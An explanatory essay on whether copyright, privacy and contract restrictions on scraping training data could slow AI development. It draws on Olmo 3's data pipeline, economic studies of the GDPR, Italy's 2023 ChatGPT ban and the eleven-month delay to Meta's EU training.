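# Legal restrictions on scraping data for AI training as a way to slow AI development: promise and limits

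## The proposal and the laws it relies on

Legal restrictions on scraping limit the copying of web pages by programs called crawlers, or what companies may do with the copies. They affect AI because developers build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, mostly from text that crawlers have collected, and developers have seldom asked the people who wrote it. Authors and publishers want restrictions so that they can charge for their work or refuse its use, and privacy regulators want restrictions that protect personal information. Since about 2022, some people who fear catastrophe from advanced AI have also wanted restrictions, because developers who cannot get text, or cannot get it quickly, might take longer to build their next models.

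*How promising are legal avenues to restrict AI training data?* (thehalliard, 2022) asked whether legal barriers to scraping could limit or delay powerful AI systems. It was posted on 10 December 2022 on LessWrong, a web forum where AI risk is a regular topic. The post called its own question naive and imagined a law requiring anyone who scrapes the internet to leave out people who had refused consent. It argued that few people would need to refuse, because the expense lies in keeping a person's data out or removing it afterwards, and that this expense could "at least buy time". Delay here means the extra time developers need to reach a given capability, compared with a world without the restriction. A restriction can add expense without causing delay, since a rich company can pay a large legal bill and still release its model as early as it would have otherwise.

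### How web text becomes a training set

A crawler starts from a list of addresses, fetches each page, follows the links and stores the results. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, does this crawling for much of the industry and gives its archive away. Developers then discard most of the data. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data and methods, started with 104 Common Crawl snapshots, up to the end of 2024, for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports the counts for each step.

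The snapshots held 252.6 billion documents. After extracting the readable text from each page's code, the team removed pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and pages not in English. That left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies cut the number to 12.8 billion, removing near-copies cut it to 9.8 billion, and removing repeated passages cut it to 9.7 billion. Software then sorted the remaining documents by topic and rated their quality, and the team used more of the higher-rated ones. The final mix contained 5.9 trillion tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Web pages supplied 76% of it, academic PDFs 14% and program code 7%. The mix included only 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those in the snapshots.

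Training comes next, beginning with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pretraining and two short follow-on stages took about 47 of the 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model. At $2 per chip-hour, the whole run would cost $2.75 million. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes much the same sequence of extraction, filtering and deduplication for a newer model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens.

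Developers can easily apply a rule about websites because they already have a blocklist. Applying a rule about people is harder because most web pages carry no machine-readable record of who wrote them, as Kandpal and Raffel (2025) point out in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*. Data cleaning can also destroy evidence of what an owner allowed. Deduplication may throw out many terms of service, according to notes on The Laboratorium (2024), a law blog.

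### Copyright, data protection and contract

Copyright protects the expression in a text, picture or program from the moment someone records it, with no formality, so it covers nearly everything on the web. A scraper makes copies and therefore needs either permission or an exception. Only the owner of the right can sue. In the United States, an owner can ask a court to order the infringer to stop, to destroy infringing copies, and to pay either the actual loss or a fixed sum of $750 to $30,000 per work, rising to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The fixed sums are the main threat to a company that has copied millions of works, but an owner can generally get them only if the work was registered before the infringement, which publishers do for their books but hardly anyone does for a blog post.

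The main American exception is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. The statute, in the text on govinfo, the US government's publications site, tells courts to weigh four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the copyrighted work;
- how much of the work the user took;
- the effect on the work's potential market or value.

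When courts decide fair use, they tend to give most weight to the purpose of the use and its effect on the market, according to CALI's *Fair Use*, a casebook chapter. Purpose seems to favor developers, because turning pages into the numbers inside a model looks different from republishing them. The amount taken counts against developers, because a crawler copies whole pages.

Other jurisdictions write the permission into the statute instead. A text and data mining exception lets anyone who meets set conditions copy works for automated analysis. The European Union put such exceptions into its 2019 copyright directive. *Share Alike and ML*, a legal study of free licences, examines how these exceptions interact with the conditions that authors attach to their work. If an exception already permits the copying, a developer may not need the licence or have to follow its conditions. With a mining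 exception, developers also know at least roughly what is allowed before they copy anything, whereas a fair use ruling comes years after the copying, and often after the model built on it has gone out of use.

Data protection law protects the people whom data describes, whether or not they wrote it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and covers personal data even on public pages. To use such data, a company needs one of six legal grounds, which include consent and a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests do not override. National authorities enforce the regulation and can order a company to stop using data or to erase it. They can also fine it up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Individuals can object, demand erasure and sue for compensation. The United States has no general federal equivalent, and the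 Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, brings privacy cases there under its power to police unfair or deceptive practices.

Under contract law, a website's terms of use can restrict copying, even of facts that copyright does not protect. The site's operator can enforce the terms by closing accounts, suing for losses or asking a court to order the copying stopped. LinkedIn relied on its user agreement in a dispute with hiQ Labs, a firm that copied public profiles to study which employees leave their jobs. The dispute began in 2017 and ended in 2022 with a judgment for LinkedIn. But terms of use bind only those who agreed to them, and a developer who downloads Common Crawl's archive gets the sites' content without visiting them or accepting their terms.

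*AI and Doctrinal Collapse* (Solow-Niederman 2026) traces the difference between American copyright and privacy law to their aims. Copyright creates incentives to write and publish, while privacy law gives people control over information about themselves. Companies take advantage of this difference. They "buy" text from the businesses that hold it, bypassing the privacy interests of the people in it, or they "ask" their own users for sweeping consent in terms of service. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has argued that its training data is public enough to escape both sets of restrictions, but has refused to disclose the data on the grounds that it is confidential. Solow-Niederman concludes that the arrangement favours established firms, which is a problem for anyone hoping that consent rules will slow those firms.

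### Five ways a restriction could cost time

The simplest way these laws could slow AI development is by making training text scarce. This works if the law removes more text than a developer can replace, while text, rather than computing power, limits progress. A few refusals under an opt-out rule, which allows use unless the owner objects, cannot remove that much. The Olmo team, for example, had a pool of 9.3 trillion tokens and trained on a mix of 5.9 trillion. An opt-in rule, which allows use only after the owner has agreed, also excludes the work of every owner who doesn't respond. *AI needs better data than the law allows* (Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert, 2025) reports that fewer than 0.01% of the images in LAION-5B, a public training dataset, were clearly licensed for unrestricted use. That figure covers only images, and it counts existing licences, not owners who would agree if asked.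 Even so, it suggests that the choice of default matters far more than the number of people who care enough to object.

A restriction could also lower the quality of the available text while barely reducing its quantity. Some sources matter much more to training than their size suggests. The Olmo team had 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, under 0.4% of its pool, and repeated them until they made up 2.6% of the final mix. If the owners of such pages refused, a developer would notice the loss. This would cause delay only if the refusing owners held text that developers value highly and can neither replace nor have another model rewrite. Shcherbakov and colleagues found that filtering by licence introduced severe bias as well as shrinking the dataset, though a biased model is not necessarily less capable.

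Restrictions could also use up developers' money and staff, which is the cost thehalliard had in mind. Kandpal and Raffel estimated what it would cost to have people write the training text of 64 language models again, at 30 words a minute and $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. For most models, the text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training. The same arithmetic applied to Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens gives about $9 billion, more than 3,000 times the cost of the run. These are replacement costs, not licence fees, and developers don't have to pay them. If a law did impose them, three of the ten developers that Kandpal and Raffel compared would owe more than their annual revenue, and only the wealthiest could carry on. The frontier developers, which train the most capable models of their time, include some of the world's richest companies.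 Expense delays them only if it exceeds what they can raise, or takes up people whom money cannot replace.

A high price for data would also change the best way to train a model. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that, for a fixed budget covering data and computing, the best plan shifts towards less data, more epochs (full passes through the same text) and a smaller model as data gets more expensive. Its supporting experiments were tiny (206 chip-hours in total), so they indicate the direction of the shift but not how much performance a frontier developer would lose.

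Compliance need not be expensive. To remove sensitive personal information from its academic PDFs, the Olmo team used one language model to check the first page of each of 156 million documents and a smaller one to check the first 5,000 characters. This screening removed 4.9% of the documents. The team's web pool held about sixty times as many documents, so screening it the same way would be a large job but not an impossible one. Compliance would become seriously expensive only if a law required something harder, such as finding everything by or about a named person who has refused consent.

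A developer cannot pay to make a court rule sooner, but waiting for a ruling slows it down only if it has to stop work in the meantime. It would have to stop if a rule required approval in advance, or if a judge or regulator halted the work before deciding the case. Otherwise, it could produce several generations of models during a lawsuit as long as LinkedIn's. Even a halt would cause delay only if the developer had no other text to train on and could not get permission by rewriting its own terms of service.

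Deletion orders can affect models that have already been trained. If an authority can make a company destroy a model, and not just the dataset, the company must train again. The Olmo figures suggest that retraining a model of that size would take at most about 47 days, the length of pretraining, because the staff keep what they learned and had already worked out the recipe on smaller models. For the order to cause even that much delay, someone must prove that the model was trained on the forbidden text, and the court must reject less burdensome remedies such as unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the model. A developer about to replace the model would lose very little.

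### Proposals from 2022 and 2023, and the replies

In another LessWrong thread from 2022, *Should we push for requiring AI training data to be licensed*, the first poster argued that slower progress would leave more time for safety research. The poster suggested paying for artists to sue OpenAI over DALL-E 2, an image generator, as the investor Peter Thiel had paid for the suit against the gossip site Gawker, because a well-funded case would be more likely to set a precedent that training needs a licence. One participant, who disclaimed any legal expertise, replied that American courts would probably find training "transformative", meaning that it puts the work to a new purpose. Anyone who wanted restrictions should therefore seek new regulation, the participant said, but licensing would favour giant companies and places with little respect for law. Others distinguished training from acquisition,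 arguing that downloading a pirated copy of a book is a separate wrong, whether or not the law allows training on it. American courts later took up that distinction.

In 2023 an organiser in touch with artists, writers and data workers drafted a similar plan for a funder. Creatives had already filed six class actions in the United States. The organiser wanted to support a carefully prepared case in Europe, where nobody had yet sued and the law looked stronger, and to use it as a template for suits over labour, pollution and harmful uses. Existing law could be used at once, whereas new statutes might take a year or two. Critics objected that nuisance suits would alienate sympathetic people inside the AI companies, and one asked whether any case could finish within 6 to 12 months. The organiser replied that a global pause would take longer still because it needs agreement among many governments,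 while lawsuits can run in parallel. The comparison is fair, but parallel suits improve the odds that one judge will order a halt without making any single suit faster.

Two entrants in an AI governance hackathon proposed a tax on data instead. Their fee multiplies a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the bytes of training data and by a rate for the type of data, then subtracts a threshold:

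fee = max(parameters × bytes × rate − threshold, 0)

Anyone who trains an existing model further pays the difference between the new fee and the old one, so nobody can avoid the fee by training in small steps. In the proposal's example, a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text owes $1 billion. At the same rate and with no threshold, a skin-cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images owes 73 cents. The scheme's appeal is this large difference, which arises because the fee multiplies parameters by the amount of training data. That product is also the usual measure of the computing power a training run uses, so the fee is close to a tax on computing, but with a loophole for developers who train on the same text repeatedly and pay for it only once.

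Another proposal from 2023 was modeled on OPEC, the oil producers' cartel. Stronger data protection laws would let people sue over any link between a chatbot's output and what they had written, and a cartel of data owners would make companies pay. However, OPEC's handful of members controlled a large share of the oil supply, whereas web text has a vast number of authors. Oil buyers also had to buy more once they had burned what they bought, while a company that has copied text once can keep it.

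In the first reply to thehalliard, a commenter called Dacyn wrote that people who do not want their data scraped can already say so in robots.txt, a website file that lists which pages crawlers may fetch. Dacyn supposed that large companies respect the file, and thought that making it a legal rule might help a little but would not matter much. Dacyn was right that developers lose little by obeying it. The Olmo team followed robots.txt and avoided paywalled pages when it crawled for academic papers, and still collected 238 million PDFs. The assumption about large companies looks weaker, since Kandpal and Raffel cite evidence that crawlers routinely ignore the file, which cannot block them by itself. Thehalliard's law would also have covered two things that robots.txt does not: the wishes of people who post on a site or appear in its pages but do not own it, and copies already in an archive.

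Some objected that the approach was indirect. "If you want to ban or monopolize such models, push for that directly," one participant wrote in the licensing thread, and called an indirect ban evil. *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* (Barnett, 2022) made a milder version of the complaint, warning against adopting the policies of artists who opposed AI to protect their livelihoods. Barnett argued that computing power, data and better algorithms all drive progress, and that blocking only one of them shapes the kind of AI that emerges without regard to whether it is safer. A law written for other purposes might also be hard to replace, and might deprive safety researchers of data they need. A commenter called scasper replied that any rule that makes risky research harder will slow it, and asked for a concrete scenario in which safety work would suffer more. Others did not think training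 wronged anyone. The December 2022 blog post *Machine Learning Consent* likened it to the way people learn from the examples around them.

Later campaigners did take the open approach. *What are ways to prevent development of dangerous AI?*, a forum post, calls for a ban on machines taking in people's data without "free express consent", alongside limits on hardware and on autonomous use. Defenders of the indirect approach also had an answer. One argued in 2023 that an environmental group trying to stop a coal power station would be foolish not to back neighbours who are suing over planning permission and a spoiled view, because the suit delays the project and adds to its costs whatever the neighbours' motives. The comparison holds only as long as the neighbours want the station stopped and would not accept money instead.

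## What Europe's privacy law cost firms that use data

The GDPR is the closest thing to a test of a broad data law. When it took effect in May 2018, American firms with no European customers carried on as before, so economists can compare similar American and European firms before and after that date. Most of the firms in these studies are ordinary businesses such as app makers, retailers and manufacturers, which presumably hold data about their customers and staff rather than text copied from other people's websites. The GDPR is also weaker than an opt-in rule, because it does not always require consent. The studies are therefore better evidence about the paperwork, legal advice and caution that a data law brings than about a shortage of text.

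### What firms have to do

Besides having a legal ground for each use of personal data, a firm must state its purpose in advance and keep to it. It must tell people how it uses their data, keep records of that use and protect the data from theft. If a project is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the firm must assess the risk before starting. When someone asks for a copy of their data, or asks to have it corrected or erased, the firm generally has a month to respond, which requires knowing where each person's data is. This usually takes software that tracks data through the firm's systems, as Martin and von Grafenstein explain in *Innovation and the GDPR* (2026), a review of the economic research.

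*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) collects surveys of what compliance costs. The averages range from $3 million to $13.2 million per company, with $70 million for the largest, and staff account for between a fifth and a half of the cost. In one survey, 28% of companies received more than 100 requests a month from individuals, and 64% handled every request by hand. Survey results depend on who responds, and firms that dislike a law have some reason to exaggerate its cost.

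### Less data, slightly higher costs

Demirer and colleagues also had the billing records of one of the world's largest cloud-computing providers, which are better evidence than surveys. They compared about 16,300 firms that used only European data centres with about 16,400 that used only American ones, matching each firm with others in its industry that had similar earlier usage. Storage in the two groups had moved in parallel before the regulation. In its first year the European firms' storage fell 12.9% relative to the American firms', and in its second year the gap reached 25.7%. Their use of computing fell by 15.4%. The European firms may not have deleted any data, as their storage may only have grown more slowly. The results were similar for firms that used only this provider, so as far as the team could tell, the firms had not simply moved to another one.

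A law that cuts firms' data by a quarter may still slow them only a little if it adds little to their costs, which the team also estimated. Data and computing were poor substitutes. When data becomes 10% more expensive relative to computing, a firm lowers its ratio of data to computing by only 3% to 4%. From the change in that ratio, the team calculated that the regulation had the same effect as a 22.4% rise in the cost of data, though firms' total costs rose by far less.

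| | Software | Services | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the cost of data | 28.1% | 20.3% | 15.3% |
| Rise in the cost of data and computing together | 5.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Data and computing as a share of all costs | 11.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Rise in total production costs | 0.62% | 0.16% | 0.08% |

The percentage increase gets smaller at two steps in the table. Firms spent over three times as much on computing as on data, so more expensive data raised the combined cost of the two only a little. That combined cost was in turn a small part of firms' total costs. For a software firm, a 5.3% rise in 11.8% of its costs raises its total costs by about 0.6%.

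These figures cover only costs that grow with the amount of data. They exclude fixed costs, such as a compliance officer's salary, and the value of projects that firms abandoned. The billing records did not show what the data was or how firms used it. The study also leaves out multinationals, a group that includes every frontier developer.

### Apps and start-ups that disappeared

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examines abandoned projects, using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the regulation took effect, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%.

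The study has no proper comparison group. The regulation covers any app with European users, wherever its developer is based, so unaffected apps are hard to find. Researchers at the University of Oxford argued in a 2022 response that the study had probably overestimated the exits for this reason, and that other factors might better explain the changes in the store. Janßen and colleagues also have some direct evidence from a survey of 650 German developers, though it missed those who had already given up. One in seven respondents had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

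The apps that left the market probably had few users, since a developer knows what an existing app earns and will pay to keep a profitable one. Nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed, and the number that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. From this the team estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps. That estimate has the same weakness as the entry figures it is based on. It also describes a market that had been gaining 200,000 products a quarter, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models, and none of them is a marginal entrant that compliance costs would drive out.

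Investors seem to have reacted too. Jia, Jin and Wagman studied them in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021). Investment in European start-ups fell by 36%, but rose by 50% for those that worked on privacy and security, according to IAPP's *Academic report*, a notice from an association of privacy professionals. A working paper from June 2025, summarised by the marketing news site PPC Land, looked at American investors. The monthly number of European deals they led fell by 20.63% and the amounts by 13.15%, both relative to deals for American ventures.

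Jia, Jin and Wagman also found that the average number of monthly investments rose slightly in the United States and elsewhere. Some of the money may therefore have moved out of Europe, which would slow European start-ups without slowing the technology. How long the effect lasted is also uncertain. Wagman told AdExchanger about a longer follow-up, but European investment halved around the time of the Covid-19 lockdowns, so it is hard to tell how much of the later decline the regulation caused.

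### One-off and lasting costs

Lasting costs matter much more than one-off costs to anyone who hopes to slow a technology over many years, because they can hold up every later project instead of delaying a firm's plans once. Firms mostly map existing data, write privacy notices and redesign systems once, but the work of answering requests, keeping data secure and assessing each new project continues. In a 2020 survey that Demirer and colleagues cite, 88% of firms spent over $1 million a year on staying compliant.

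Industry experts interviewed for *Unlocking growth* (Decarolis and Firullo, 2025) said that the largest lasting expense was working out what the law required. The regulation sets out principles instead of detailed rules, so lawyers have to interpret it again for each new use. Amazon paid for the research, but the claim is plausible anyway.

In the cloud records, the gap in data use between European and American firms widened for two years and began to level off in late 2020 and early 2021, although the pandemic and a new Californian privacy law make those last months harder to interpret. If the gap did level off, European firms continued to use less data but stopped falling further behind.

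Surveys by the German trade association Bitkom look worse. In 2019, 14% of the companies that responded said the regulation had caused an innovation project to fail or kept them from trying one. In every year since 2020, the figure has been at least 56%. Martin and von Grafenstein find this worrying, but they also report an econometric analysis of a different German survey in which total innovation did not fall up to 2020. Firms shifted towards improving existing kinds of product. Sales from products new to the market fell by 0.9%, and sales from products new only to the firm rose by 1.8%.

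The best evidence of lost time comes from medicine. Kang and Kao compared drug companies by how much of their research they had done in Europe before 2018. Those that had done the most there ran about 18% fewer mid-stage (Phase II) trials afterwards, UCLA Anderson Review reports, and the effect was "immediate and persistent". Trials under the regulation took longer and were less likely to finish. *Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments* (Koski, 2025) found that stricter privacy laws led drug and biotechnology firms to cut their research spending, with the decline still visible in the fourth year. A drug trial needs new personal data from every participant, so delays in handling that data delay the trial.

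Small firms generally bore more of the cost. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the cost of data rose 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest fifth. Large companies have lawyers and can spread a fixed cost over more sales. They also tend to deal with their users directly. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a legal overview, identifies this as an advantage under the law because such firms do not have to get their users' data through someone else. Martin and von Grafenstein cite a study in which the reorganisation forced by the regulation made it easier for large American financial companies to adopt AI. Enforcement, however, favours small firms. Decarolis and Firullo found that many of them do not comply and face little oversight, while large firms bear the full cost of compliance.

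### Evidence from AI research and AI products

Studies of AI itself are fewer and weaker. *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025) counted AI patents in American records for inventors from 48 countries between 2000 and 2019. EU countries produced 10.8% fewer a year than the comparison with other countries would have predicted. However, the paper dates the regulation's effect from 2011, and the European Commission did not formally propose the regulation until January 2012, so firms could hardly have been complying with it in 2011. The paper reports that the effect also appears with a start date of 2016 or 2018. But its main model does not give each country its own baseline, and AI research grew rapidly in the 2010s in countries such as China for reasons unrelated to European privacy law.

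Two student theses found weaker evidence of harm. *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation* (Rydfors, 2025) compared AI patents in Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with those in Canada and Israel and found no significant effect. Israel is a doubtful comparison, since Yoon and colleagues excluded it because they considered its privacy law about as strict as the GDPR. Desmet (2025) looked at patents, publications and investment across the EU and found mostly negative effects, but they were too small to distinguish from chance.

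Rydfors looked for a shift towards methods that need less data, which a data law might be expected to encourage, but did not find one. *Data-Biased Innovation*, a working paper on patent applications from 57 countries, found that AI moved substantially towards methods that need more data over the 2010s. Established firms' share of the patents grew at the same time.

In Bitkom's 2024 survey, 52% of companies said the regulation obstructed their use of AI, up from 34% a year earlier. About half of those companies said it made it more complicated to train models with enough data. Few German companies train models close to the frontier, so most of these answers presumably concern smaller systems and customer data.

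For frontier developers, the most direct evidence is about when their products reach Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. It reports that 11% of them reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. According to Figueiredo (2026), writing for the news service MLex, the GDPR accounted for most of the delays with a regulatory cause, and the researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's newer AI Act had caused any. But the UK kept a nearly identical version of the GDPR when it left the EU, so the text of the law cannot explain why delays were more common in the EU. GovAI also had to infer the causes from public sources, and Euronews (2026) notes that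 technology companies increasingly blame European rules for late launches.

More importantly, these delays hold up the sale of finished models. If a company releases a model in Paris three months after New York, the model was already finished when it went on sale in New York.

### From ordinary firms to frontier developers

The leading American developers all have European users, so the regulation already applies to them. GovAI's list begins one month after the regulation took effect, and nearly all development of large language models has happened since. The regulation has clearly not stopped that progress, though it may have slowed it. *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours lighter rules, suggests that access to training data may help explain why American organisations produced 40 notable models in 2025,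 Chinese ones 15 and European ones 3. Perhaps it does, but the regulation also covers American companies with European customers, so it is unlikely to be the main cause of their lead.

Friction on the scale that Demirer and colleagues measured might delay a frontier developer, depending on how much of its budget goes to data. Developers rarely publish that share, but some prices are known. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) lists OpenAI's deals with the publishers News Corp (over $250 million for five years) and Dotdash Meredith ($16 million a year), and Google's deal with the discussion site Reddit ($60 million a year). Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data for AI labs, has annual revenue of about $450 million. These figures cover only individual contracts and one supplier's revenue, and exclude what developers spend on crawling and filtering.

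Suppose a developer spends a tenth of its budget on data, which is several times the 2% to 3% share for software firms in the cloud study. If the regulation raised the cost of data by 14%, as it did for the largest firms in that study, the developer would need a budget 1.4% bigger to do the same work. A developer that doubles its spending every year would make up that difference in about a week. At the 28% increase that software firms faced, it would need two weeks, or about ten weeks if half its budget went on data. This calculation assumes that spending doubles every year and that money is the only constraint, but the data share or the rise in cost would have to be very large for it to give a delay of a year.

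Delays could be much longer if the law held up work that money cannot speed up, as it apparently did in the drug trials. The GDPR does not put developers who train on scraped text in that position, because they can claim a legitimate interest in the data without contacting the people described. Under an opt-in rule, they would have to wait for answers from millions of people, and the cost of storing customer records in 2019 is a poor guide to how long that would take. Under the present law, developers face a comparable wait only when a regulator disputes their legal ground and orders them to stop, as Italy's did with ChatGPT in 2023.

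## Privacy regulators halt ChatGPT in Italy and Meta's training in Europe

European privacy regulators can order a company to stop using personal data while they are still investigating it. Copyright owners rarely have such a quick way to interrupt training before a court rules. Italy's regulator used this power against OpenAI in March 2023, and Italians lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks. Ireland's regulator got Meta to postpone training in June 2024 without issuing a formal order, and Meta began training on Europeans' posts eleven months later than planned. Neither interruption seems to have delayed either company's most capable model.

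### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some subscribers. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of it from press reports and opened an investigation. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy until the investigation was over. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the Garante's four objections: OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, it had no proper legal ground for training on that data, ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and nothing kept out children under 13, whom OpenAI's terms excluded.

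The objection about legal grounds mattered most for training. A company can publish a notice or add an age check within days, but if it has no legal ground for using text about people, it must find one or stop using the text.

OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy. Taken literally, the order also covered Italians' details in the scraped text that OpenAI trained on, and blocking Italian users could not take those details out of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. Users elsewhere kept the service. OpenAI's executives met the Garante by video on 5 April, and six days later the Garante set nine conditions for lifting the ban. Under Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), OpenAI had until 30 April to meet seven of them, which required it to:

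- publish a notice explaining how it trained on personal data, and show it to users before they registered;
- let people in Italy object to the use of their data, whether or not they used ChatGPT;
- correct false information about people, or erase their data if correction was technically impossible;
- ask users their age;
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data, and rely on either consent or "legitimate interest".

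The other two conditions, a plan for verifying ages and a publicity campaign, had later deadlines.

The choice of legal ground mattered most for training. Consent would have required people to opt in. OpenAI chose legitimate interest, which lets a company use personal data without asking if it has a lawful purpose, it needs the data for that purpose, and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. The company makes this assessment itself and must be able to show it to a regulator. People can object, so in practice legitimate interest works as an opt-out rule.

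On 28 April OpenAI told the Garante that it had met the seven conditions, according to the decision in which the regulator later fined the company, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante privacy, 2024). ChatGPT was available in Italy again that day (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*).

OpenAI had written a privacy notice, added a question about age and created forms for objecting, but had removed little or no training data. ThePrint reported that objectors had to supply detailed personal information, including prompts that showed ChatGPT using their data. OpenAI was still researching how to correct errors. In November 2023 it told the Garante that it fixed them with further training where it could, and otherwise kept the information out of ChatGPT's answers. Neither method changes the text used in pretraining. OpenAI said that over 99%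 of that text came from public sources such as Common Crawl, and that it could not exclude personal information in advance because models need it to learn how language works. The Garante could have tested that claim by ordering OpenAI to delete a dataset or a model, but it never did.

The order did not delay a frontier model either, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 on 14 March, sixteen days earlier. It affected ChatGPT's 1.8 million monthly users in Italy and the OpenAI staff who dealt with the Garante. OpenAI described itself in the proceedings as a small research organisation with limited resources, so diverting its managers' attention for a month may have done it some harm. But the work was mostly drafting documents and building web forms, which would not have occupied the people training its next model.

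### A €15 million fine, annulled

The Garante finished its investigation on 2 November 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2023. Of this, €9 million was for the missing legal ground, poor privacy notices and lack of age checks, and €320,000 was for failing to report the March 2023 bug to the regulator. The remaining €5.68 million was for running a weaker publicity campaign than the Garante had ordered.

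Even the finding about the legal ground was narrow. The Garante found only that OpenAI could not show it had chosen any legal ground by 30 November 2022, the day it launched ChatGPT. OpenAI's first draft of the assessment dated from 24 February 2023, so it might have avoided this part of the case by writing the document three months earlier. The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interest could justify the training, which it considered a question for the Irish regulator.

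OpenAI had argued that the GDPR did not apply to it before ChatGPT's launch because it had no European office and offered no service to Europeans. The Garante likewise applied the regulation only from the launch date, although OpenAI had collected the text and trained the model before then. On that reading, a developer without a European office can train a model first and establish a legal basis when it is ready to sell to Europeans. The regulation would then restrict entry to the European market but not the training itself.

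OpenAI appealed, and on 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the whole decision (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company that handles data across several EU countries normally answers to one lead regulator, in the country of its main or only European establishment. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as that establishment on 15 February 2024, twenty days after the Garante began formal proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, but the court held that any case without a final decision should have moved to Ireland. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. PPC Land reports that the court's full reasoning became available only on 28 May 2026.

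The fine had been the only final decision by any European regulator about ChatGPT's launch period, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states had also opened investigations in 2023, but none had published a final decision by the time of the ruling. According to the essay, the Garante could still appeal, and the Italian ban forced OpenAI to make changes it would not have made voluntarily. The claim about the ban is probably right, and the changes matter for privacy, but they limited what OpenAI could train on only if people objected.

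A single lead regulator could help or hurt a campaign for delay. A developer can choose its regulator by choosing where to open an office, and then has to satisfy one authority instead of 27. But if that authority objects, training on European data can stop across the whole EU, as it did for Meta.

### Eleven months for Meta

Meta runs its European business from Dublin, so its lead regulator is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. In March 2024 Meta told the commission that it wanted to train its language model on what adults in Europe had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. On 10 June it announced that training would begin on the 26th.

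noyb, an Austrian privacy group, had already filed complaints in eleven European countries. It argued that Meta should ask for consent. The EU's highest court had ruled in 2023 that Meta could not rely on legitimate interest for personalised advertising, and noyb thought the case for training an AI system of unstated purpose was weaker still. The Irish commission had concerns of its own, and on 14 June Meta agreed to wait. It was disappointed and remained "highly confident" that its plan was lawful, according to Law360's *Meta delays EU AI launch after Irish DPC intervenes* (2024). noyb continued with its complaints.

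Meta started training on 27 May 2025, 335 days after the planned date of 26 June 2024. A German court judgment, published by the consumer group Verbraucherzentrale NRW, gives dates that break down the delay. The Irish commission took 70 days, until 4 September, to formally ask the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, for an opinion on training AI with personal data. The board normally has eight weeks, but its chair extended the deadline because the subject was complex, and the members adopted the opinion on 17 December, 104 days after the request. Meta and the regulators spent the remaining 161 days revising the plan.

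The opinion gave regulators general criteria but did not rule on Meta's case. Under its criteria, legitimate interest could justify training if the company passed the three tests in the particular case. Meta then sent the Irish commission a revised plan and made changes the commission recommended. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta gave users more notice, made its objection form easier to use and available inside its apps, removed some identifying details from the data, and added filters to the training data and the model's output.

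Malta's regulator, the IDPC, warned in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* that anyone who wanted to keep past posts out of training had to submit the form before the end of May 2025. In *Meta is allowed to use your public data*, heise online doubted that objecting would help much, because a model retains what it has learned. Users could also keep their posts out by making them all private, but that would defeat the purpose of posting publicly.

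Opponents tried several times to stop the training before it began. Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April and applied for an injunction on 12 May, and noyb sent its own demand on 14 May. Hamburg's data protection commissioner began urgent proceedings to keep Germans' data out of the training for at least three more months, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). But on 21 May the Irish commission announced that it would monitor the training and required Meta to report in October. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused the injunction on 23 May, and Meta started training on schedule.

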